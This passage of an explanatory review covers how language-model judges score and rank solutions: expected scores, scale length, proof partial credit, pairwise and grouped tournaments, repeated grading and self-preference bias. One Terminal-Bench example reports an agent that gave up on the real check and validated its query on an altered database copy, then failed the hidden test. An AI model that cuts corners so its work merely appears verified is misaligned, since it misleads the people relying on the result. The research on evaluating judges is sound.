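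A judge's probabilities show less uncertainty when it writes out its reasoning before scoring. With GPT-4o, their spread shrank from about 10% of the scale to 4%, presumably because the explanation already contained a verdict. The advantage of the expected score also shrank, from 4.0 points to 2.3, but on RewardBench's reasoning section, which consists of mathematics and coding, it stayed at about 7.5 points. These were brief explanations by a 2024 model, however, and a judge that reasons at length may put nearly all its probability on one score.

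The expected score also discards some information, since a judge that splits its probability between 10 and 2 can have the same average as one that puts it all on 6. Wang and colleagues tried subtracting a measure of how far the likely scores fall below the average. In the example above, this lowers 9.45 to about 8.9 and 7.2 to about 4.8, so the gap between the doubtful program and the other one widens. The change improved GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly, from 88.0% to 88.4%.

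### The granularity experiment

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies expected scores to the work of AI agents on Terminal-Bench 2. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the records of two attempts at the same task and scores each from 1 to 20, where 1 means incorrect, 10 borderline and 20 correct. It writes each score as a letter instead of a number, so that software can read the probability of every possible score from a single token.

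With ordinary scoring, 27% of comparisons ended in a tie, while with expected scores none did. The paper doesn't make clear how many points the ordinary scale had, but an earlier post on the method by Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) uses a scale of 1 to 8 as its example. As a setting called G rose from 1 to 20, the share of comparisons in which the successful attempt scored higher rose from 73.1% to 77.5%.

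The paper describes G as the number of score levels, but with only one level, every attempt would get the same score and the judge could never choose correctly. The software probably counted only the most probable score at G = 1 and averaged over the 20 most probable scores at G = 20. This fits the paper's introduction, which describes the experiment as increasing the number of token probabilities extracted. If so, the experiment compares two ways of calculating a score from the judge's output and doesn't show that a 20-point scale is better than a shorter one.

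Part of the gain probably comes from the experiment counting every tie as a failure, since an attempt has to score strictly higher to count as the judge's choice. The two accuracies appear to be averages over 16 gradings of each pair, and even with that many gradings the ordinary judge tied on 5.5% of pairs. Breaking those ties at random would add about 2.7 points to its accuracy, more than half of the 4.4-point gain.

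GPT-5.5 and some other leading models don't reveal their probabilities, so Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of each pair, gave it to Gemini 2.5 Flash and read Gemini's probabilities. Accuracy with one grading rose from 74.9%, using GPT-5.5's own printed scores, to 80.1%. But GPT-5.5's scores had tied on 10.9% of pairs, and by the same calculation, breaking those ties with a coin would have given about 80.4%. Expected scores seem to have added nothing here beyond removing ties.

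They did more in one case the researchers examined closely. Two agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the outputs directly. The other gave up waiting and compared them on an altered copy of the database, and its query failed the hidden test. Gemini noticed this flaw but called it minor. The table shows the results of 100 gradings of the pair.

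| Method | Right attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 1 to 20 | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Breaking the 88 ties by coin flip would have added about 44 successes, for a total of 56, so the expected scores did better than chance. However, the ordinary judge never preferred the wrong attempt, and a developer who can run more tests after a tie might prefer the ties to 23 confident mistakes. The last two rows also directly compare scale lengths, although for only one pair of attempts.

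### Matching people's scores and ranking solutions

Li and colleagues favor a short scale and Kwok and colleagues a fine one, but the two results don't conflict. Li and colleagues measured whether judges give the same scores as people, while Kwok and colleagues measured whether a right solution scores higher than a wrong one. A judge that is too generous to every solution can differ from people's scores and still score right solutions above wrong ones.

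Li and colleagues changed the range in the prompt and used the score that the judge printed, while Kwok and colleagues mainly changed how software reads the score. A developer could do both by asking for a score from 0 to 5 and calculating its expected value. The expected score is worth using to choose among solutions when the model's probabilities are available. When reporting average marks, it is more important to use the experts' scale and check the judge's marks against theirs.

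### Pass or fail, four marks, or the full scale

Grading proofs also raises the question of partial credit. The 2026 conference slides for *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* describe a nearly complete solution to Problem 4 of the 2025 IMO. The problem is to find every possible first term of a sequence in which each later term is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the term before it.

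An expert gave the solution 6 points out of 7. A judge using the 0 to 7 scale also gave it 6. It found the main steps sound, including the proof that every term is a multiple of 6, and noted only a small arithmetic slip. A judge that could only pass or fail the solution failed it, citing an incorrect inequality and a false side claim.

Whether a proof worth 6 points should pass depends on the pass mark. It should fail if only a perfect proof passes, as in Naik and colleagues' tests, but pass if 6 points are enough, as in Grayzel's. Either way, a pass or fail can't show that this proof is much better than one with no useful ideas. A pass/fail judge may also be unable to tell a proof worth 5 points from one worth 7, according to the slides.

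Luong and colleagues and Grayzel both used a scale with four marks (0, 1, 6 and 7), which lies between these extremes. It suits the proof from the 2025 IMO because it includes 6, the mark for a complete proof with minor errors. The table shows how each expert mark changes if a judge agrees with the expert but must choose the nearest available mark.

| Expert's mark | Pass or fail, with 6 as the pass mark | Nearest of the four marks |
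|---|---|---|
| 0 | fail | 0 |
| 1 | fail | 1 |
| 2 | fail | 1 |
| 3 | fail | 1 |
| 4 | fail | 6 |
| 5 | fail | 6 |
| 6 | pass | 6 |
| 7 | pass | 7 |

Rounding scores to the four marks loses little information about most olympiad solutions, which earn 0 to 2 or 5 to 7 points, because it changes their scores by at most one point. But it also turns proofs worth 4 or 5 points from fails into passes, which accounts for most of the proofs that Grayzel's unanimous panel wrongly passed. A developer who wants a pass-or-fail verdict is better off asking the grader for one directly, or adding a mark for substantial but incomplete proofs.

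Partial credit is most useful for choosing among solutions to hard problems. On about half of the problems in ProofGrader's selection test, even a perfect pass/fail judge with a pass mark of 6 would have failed every proof, so the choice among them would have been random.

Software can get a finer score from a pass/fail judge by reading the probability of a pass, but this probability can saturate too. Kwok and colleagues describe this problem with TOPReward, a robotics method that reads the probability a model gives to the word "true". That probability tended to reach 100% early in a video, even if the robot later failed. TOPReward identified which of two videos showed more progress 74.7% of the time, compared with 81.5% for a single grading with expected scores on a 20-point scale. Both methods used Qwen 3.6 models but different prompts, so the scale may not account for the whole difference.

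The full scale is useful only to the extent that the judge can tell its marks apart. In Mahdavi and colleagues' tests without a marking scheme, Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely gave the lowest marks, though it could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones. Without a marking scheme, pass or fail better reflects what such a judge can distinguish.

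## Do comparisons and repeated grading help?

Comparing solutions side by side usually helps a judge find a correct one, and grading them several times makes its choice more stable. But repeated grading can't correct a mistake that the judge makes nearly every time, and after many rounds most of the remaining errors are of that kind.

Buvanesh and colleagues give an example from HMMT. Three positive numbers x, y and z satisfy three equations, and the problem asks for the smallest possible value of xyz. Two sets of numbers fit the equations, with products 576 and 1/576. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B wrote 128 solutions, of which 45 gave the right answer, 1/576, and 67 gave 576. The mistake was to assume that all three numbers are greater than 1. The same model then rated one of the wrong solutions from 1 to 10. It gave the solution a 10 in 19 of 20 trials when it graded it alone, but a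 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 trials when it graded it in a random group of four.

A solution with a different answer points to the missing case, which nothing in the wrong solution does. About three quarters of random groups that include this wrong solution also include a right one. In one such group, the judge identified the disagreement, checked whether the numbers could be less than 1, and scored the three wrong solutions 1 and the right one 10.

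A judge that grades solutions in separate prompts also lacks a common standard. It may give one program an 8 because the code is long and another a 10 because it finds no fault, without comparing their chances of working. On one LiveCodeBench problem in Singh and colleagues' tests, the judge gave an 8 to the only correct program out of 16 and a 10 to a wrong one, but it ranked the correct program first when it compared programs directly.

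Singh and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of contests, each solution has a strength u, and solution i beats solution j with probability 1 / (1 + e^(uⱼ − uᵢ)). Adding 5 to every strength leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can show which solutions are stronger without showing how good any of them is. Ranking therefore requires less information than grading. Only experiments can show whether judges grade badly.

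### How V1 runs a tournament

Comparing every pair among 16 solutions would take 120 calls to the judge. Singh and colleagues' system, V1, uses one to three comparisons per solution, so at most 48. In each comparison, the judge rates both solutions from 1 to 10, and the higher rating wins. V1 gives more weight to clear wins. If the two ratings are rᵢ and rⱼ, the weight of the comparison is

w = max(|rᵢ − rⱼ| / 9, 0.1)

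A solution's overall score is its weighted win rate, Σwv / Σw, where w is the weight of each comparison and v is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Suppose a solution wins one comparison by 9 to 2, loses another by 6 to 7 and ties a third. The weights are 0.78, 0.11 and 0.1, so its score is (0.78 + 0.05) / 0.99, or about 0.84, compared with an unweighted win rate of 0.5.

V1 chooses the pairs in two phases. In the coverage phase, it starts with random pairs, then pairs each solution that still needs comparisons with the one whose current score is closest. This phase continues until every solution has been compared with at least two others, so that one unlucky comparison can't eliminate a good solution.

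The other phase works like a Swiss-system chess tournament, in which players meet opponents with similar results. V1 sorts the solutions by score and pairs those with similar scores, at most eight places apart. It then updates the scores, sorts again, and repeats this until it has used all its comparisons. It chooses the solution with the highest final score.

### What V1 gained

The table shows how many percentage points V1 gained over pointwise scoring when the same model wrote 16 solutions and judged them.

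| Benchmark | Problems | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 165 | +7.3 | +6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, version 5 | 279 | +8.6 | +4.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 30 | +10.0 | +6.7 |

HMMT has few problems, so these gains amount to only three and two problems, respectively. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each bug. Always taking the first patch fixed 26.3% of the bugs, pointwise scoring fixed 28.3%, and V1 fixed 33.3%. In one case, two patches added the same check to a plotting library, but one had a wrongly indented line. Pointwise scoring chose the faulty patch, and V1 chose the correct one.

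V1 helped most on hard problems. On the hard problems in a newer version of LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-20B had a success rate of 40.2% with a single attempt, and using V1 to choose among 16 attempts raised the rate to 63.9%. On the easy problems, 99.3% of single attempts already succeeded.

These gains come partly from repetition. With 48 comparisons among 16 solutions, each solution gets six ratings on average, while the pointwise judge rated each solution once. When Singh and colleagues gave each method a total of 64 calls, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on the coding benchmarks with V1 and 33% with pointwise scoring. But the pointwise version used its extra calls to write and grade 16 more solutions rather than to grade the same ones again. When Buvanesh and colleagues had the pointwise judge grade each solution repeatedly, it reached about the same peak accuracy as V1 on LiveCodeBench.

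Comparisons can also mislead a judge. A bug in the web framework Django caused an error when a program combined two kinds of database filter. Pointwise scoring chose the right patch, a small change to one function, but V1 chose a patch that edited two files, added an extra check and broke another feature. Singh and colleagues suggest that a more complicated patch can look more thorough next to a simple one. On the problem where pointwise scoring gave all 16 programs a 10, V1 chose a wrong one, perhaps because small differences in style decided the comparisons.

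Training a model to compare its own solutions also helped. With the same number of training attempts, a version of Qwen3-4B trained and tested with pairwise scoring reached 53.9% on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 47.4% for one trained and tested with pointwise scoring.

### Bias and variance in a ranking

Buvanesh and colleagues divide a judge's ranking errors into a consistent part and a random part. Take one right and one wrong solution, and let Z be 1 if the wrong one scores at least as high as the right one, and 0 otherwise. If this error happens with probability p, the mean of Z is p and its variance is p(1 − p). Because Z is always 0 or 1, Z² equals Z, and therefore

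p = E[Z²] = (E[Z])² + Var(Z) = p² + p(1 − p)

The researchers call p² the squared bias and p(1 − p) the variance. If there are R right and W wrong solutions, there are R × W right–wrong pairs, and the expected ranking error is the average over all of them:

ranking error = (1 / (R × W)) × Σ [pᵢⱼ² + pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)]

Here i indexes the wrong solutions and j the right ones. A tie counts as an error, so score saturation appears as bias in this measure. For example, if a judge always gives both solutions a 10, p is 1 and the whole error is bias.

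Suppose a judge compares the same pair three times, and each verdict is independently wrong with probability p. The majority verdict is wrong if two or three of the verdicts are wrong, which happens with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

| p for one verdict | Squared bias | Variance | p for a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
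| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.97 |

Repetition helps when the judge is usually right about a pair and hurts when it is usually wrong. If p is 0.3 for half of the pairs and 0.7 for the other half, the ranking error is 0.5 both before and after the vote. The variance falls from 0.21 to 0.17 and the squared bias rises from 0.29 to 0.33, so the judge becomes more consistent but not more accurate.

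Averaging scores has a similar effect. A right solution with the higher average score can still rank lower by chance after one round of grading, but more rounds make this less likely. Squared bias therefore falls at first as rounds are added, as in the row for p = 0.3. If the wrong solution has the higher average, more rounds make the wrong order nearly certain.

### Random groups of four

Buvanesh and colleagues' own method, SCORPIO, is simpler than V1. It shuffles the solutions, divides them into groups of four, and has the judge rate all four in one call, then reshuffles and repeats. Each solution's score is the average of its ratings. For 128 solutions, one round takes 32 calls, compared with 128 for pointwise scoring, so the same number of calls gives each solution more ratings.

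SCORPIO was tested on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, with each model judging 128 of its own solutions to every problem. On HMMT and a set of logic puzzles and games, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than that of V1 or pointwise scoring, whichever did better. It matched the better method's best accuracy with 17% to 41% less compute. On LiveCodeBench, all three methods reached similar accuracy, though SCORPIO used somewhat less compute with GPT-OSS-20B.

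Larger groups of solutions reduced variance more for the same cost, but groups of eight had a higher bias on LiveCodeBench than smaller groups, perhaps because eight programs are harder to compare at once.

Averaged over the two models and three benchmarks, SCORPIO's accuracy in choosing a solution was still 14.3 points below pass@128, the share of problems for which at least one of the 128 solutions was correct. Part of that gap may be impossible to close on HMMT, where a correct final answer counts even if it was a lucky guess that no judge should trust.

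More rounds of grading are unlikely to close the rest of the gap. Between 10 and 20 rounds, variance fell by 19% to 28%, while squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. Buvanesh and colleagues fitted a curve to the falling variance and estimated that, with unlimited rounds, bias would make up 91% to 99% of the error.

That estimate is less informative than it appears. With unlimited rounds, every average score would settle at a fixed value. Almost every pair would then always come out in the same order, so bias would make up nearly all the error of any imperfect judge. The size of the remaining bias is more informative. When Qwen3.5-4B judged its own programs for LiveCodeBench, it still misordered 23% of the pairs containing one correct and one incorrect program after 20 rounds, and bias accounted for 18 of those 23 percentage points.

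The researchers found the same pattern with a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and used SCORPIO to choose one. Its accuracy leveled off about 9 points below pass@8. Variance was still falling at that point, but bias had stopped falling. The judge compared summaries of the attempts, however, so some of its errors may come from details the summaries left out.

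Grouped scores can also guide a model while it is still solving a problem. In one method, a model repeatedly writes new solutions after reading several earlier ones. When GPT-OSS-20B did this on LiveCodeBench, increasing the pool from 8 to 128 solutions lowered its final accuracy by 6 points. On one problem, 5.8% of the first solutions tried to call a tool that wasn't available, and the model copied this mistake until 40% of the final pool contained it. Keeping only the better-scoring half after each round removed nearly all the solutions with this mistake and raised accuracy on that problem from 40% to 87%.

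### Close rivals or random opponents

V1 compares solutions with similar scores, because comparing solutions with very different scores usually gives a predictable result and so adds little information. In Singh and colleagues' test on LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-20B reached 76.3% with V1's choice of pairs and 72.5% with random pairs, a difference of five problems out of 131.

Buvanesh and colleagues also compared V1 with random pairing by running SCORPIO with groups of two. Random pairing reduced variance faster on both HMMT and LiveCodeBench, probably because the judge's verdicts are less consistent for closely matched candidates. V1 had lower bias on LiveCodeBench but higher bias on HMMT. With enough grading, random pairing had a total ranking error similar to or lower than V1's.

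These results don't necessarily conflict. Singh and colleagues chose among 16 solutions with at most 48 comparisons, while Buvanesh and colleagues had 128 solutions and larger budgets. The measures also differ, since one counts how often the top choice is right and the other counts errors over all right–wrong pairs. SCORPIO averages ratings, while V1 counts wins, and a win over a weak opponent is little evidence that a solution is right. Random grouping is easier to build, and the evidence for it is stronger so far because Buvanesh and colleagues repeated their tests 20 times and covered mathematics as well as code.

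Kwok and colleagues use a third method, which first places the attempts in a random ring and compares neighbors, so that each attempt appears once in the first position and once in the second. It then compares every attempt with a few leaders from that round. With 16 attempts and two leaders, the two rounds take about 45 comparisons in total. They report higher accuracy than V1 with fewer comparisons. In Buvanesh and colleagues' tests with GPT-OSS-20B, however, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 8 points higher than this method's on HMMT, and SCORPIO matched it on LiveCodeBench with less computation.

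Verdicts can contradict each other in any tournament. *TrustJudge* (2025) found that judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case the winner depends partly on which pairs the system compares. When comparing two answers directly, a judge may also prefer the one it scored lower when it graded them separately.

### Repeated grades and separate criteria

Kwok and colleagues also tested repeated grading on Terminal-Bench 2. Using expected scores, the judge gave the successful attempt the higher score in 74.7% of pairs after one grading and in 77.5% after averaging 16 gradings. The researchers explain that early repeats remove random errors, while later ones add little because the judge makes the same mistakes on hard pairs each time.

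They also split correctness into three criteria: whether the attempt meets every requirement of the task, whether its output has the expected form, and whether its record is free of signs of failure. Each criterion alone gave an accuracy between 75.2% and 76.4%, and averaging the three gave 78.3%. Different criteria can expose different mistakes, which repeating one criterion can't do. But the average uses three times as many grades as a single criterion, so some of the gain may come from repetition. The paper doesn't compare the average with three repeats of the best criterion.

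With repeated grading and all three criteria, the system chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, and the chosen attempt succeeded 86.5% of the time. Choosing a successful attempt whenever there was one would have raised the rate to 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge chose among patches by three different models and reached 78.2%, only 1.4 points above the 76.8% that the best of the three models achieved alone.

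### Different verdicts from the same judge

A judge may change its verdict even if the prompt stays the same, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight models each grade the same texts three times. They measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On chat replies from MT-Bench, alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations.

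The table shows how accurately the models judged whether a summary agreed with its source. Accuracy here is balanced accuracy.

| Judge | One run, average | Majority of three runs | One run without randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 model | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Majority voting improved each judge's results by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off randomness makes judges less accurate, but the differences are no larger than the usual variation between runs. Without randomness, a judge repeats the same verdict whether or not it is right.

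*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran many more repeats on fewer tasks. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared a pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that task. The rate was higher for coding, at 39% for GPT-4o-mini and 22% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only three tasks involved coding. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so ordinary comparisons may be more stable.

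Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduced the share of differing verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining differences to technical variation in how OpenAI runs the models. Another possible cause is the order of the answers, which changed at random between trials in the main experiment. If it also changed at temperature zero, a judge that always chose the first answer would split its verdicts about evenly, and one task did have a 50% split.

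It took 11 votes, on average, for the majority to match the majority of all 50 trials 95% of the time. Since all 50 trials come from the same judge, this measures the verdict's stability rather than its correctness. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, an effect that voting with only one version of the prompt can't reveal.

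### Self-preference and different judges

A judge shows *self-preference* if it favors answers because it wrote them. This is hard to measure, because a strong model's answers may be better. Even a judge that prefers its own wrong answer may just be unable to solve the problem, and might have accepted another model's wrong answer too. A fair test therefore needs a baseline for how often the judge makes such mistakes on answers it didn't write. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeats four earlier kinds of experiment with such a baseline, including tests on mathematics and code.

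A judge's preference for its own answers can extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favored models from their own family or models that behave like them. Stephan and colleagues found a different bias, toward answers by the stronger of two solvers, so a judge can be unfair even when neither answer is its own.

In V1 and SCORPIO, the judge wrote all the solutions, so a general preference for its own work shouldn't affect its choice. But it may share the misunderstanding that produced the wrong ones. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favor solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that training in reasoning can strengthen this tendency. Judges from another model family often improved results more than self-verification did. Stronger models were less useful for checking their own work and more useful for checking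 the work of other families.

Buvanesh and colleagues tested this by having other models judge Qwen3.5-4B's solutions, using SCORPIO and 20 rounds of grading. The table compares self-verification with judging by GPT-OSS-20B.

| Judge | HMMT: pairs ranked wrongly | HMMT: right solution chosen | LiveCodeBench: pairs ranked wrongly | LiveCodeBench: right solution chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 17% | 67.6% | 23% | 57.0% |
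| GPT-OSS-20B | 7% | 75.0% | 13% | 71.6% |

GPT-OSS-20B had a lower bias, but it is also a more capable model. Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the solver's own family, also had a lower bias. Ability therefore explains at least part of the improvement, and the experiment doesn't show how much comes from using a different family.

Another judge, Google's Gemma-4-E4B, separates the two factors better. On LiveCodeBench, its squared bias was about the same as Qwen3.5-4B's (0.17 and 0.18), so being from another family wasn't enough to reduce it. But the two judges made partly different mistakes. Qwen correctly ranked 6.2% of the pairs that Gemma got wrong, as a share of all pairs, and Gemma correctly ranked 7.7% that Qwen got wrong. Combining their scores might therefore correct some errors that repetition can't. Buvanesh and colleagues didn't test this, though, and voting among judges with different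 biases gained little in Grayzel's tests on proofs. By these figures, there were also about 15% of pairs that both judges got wrong, and even a perfect way of choosing between their verdicts wouldn't correct those.
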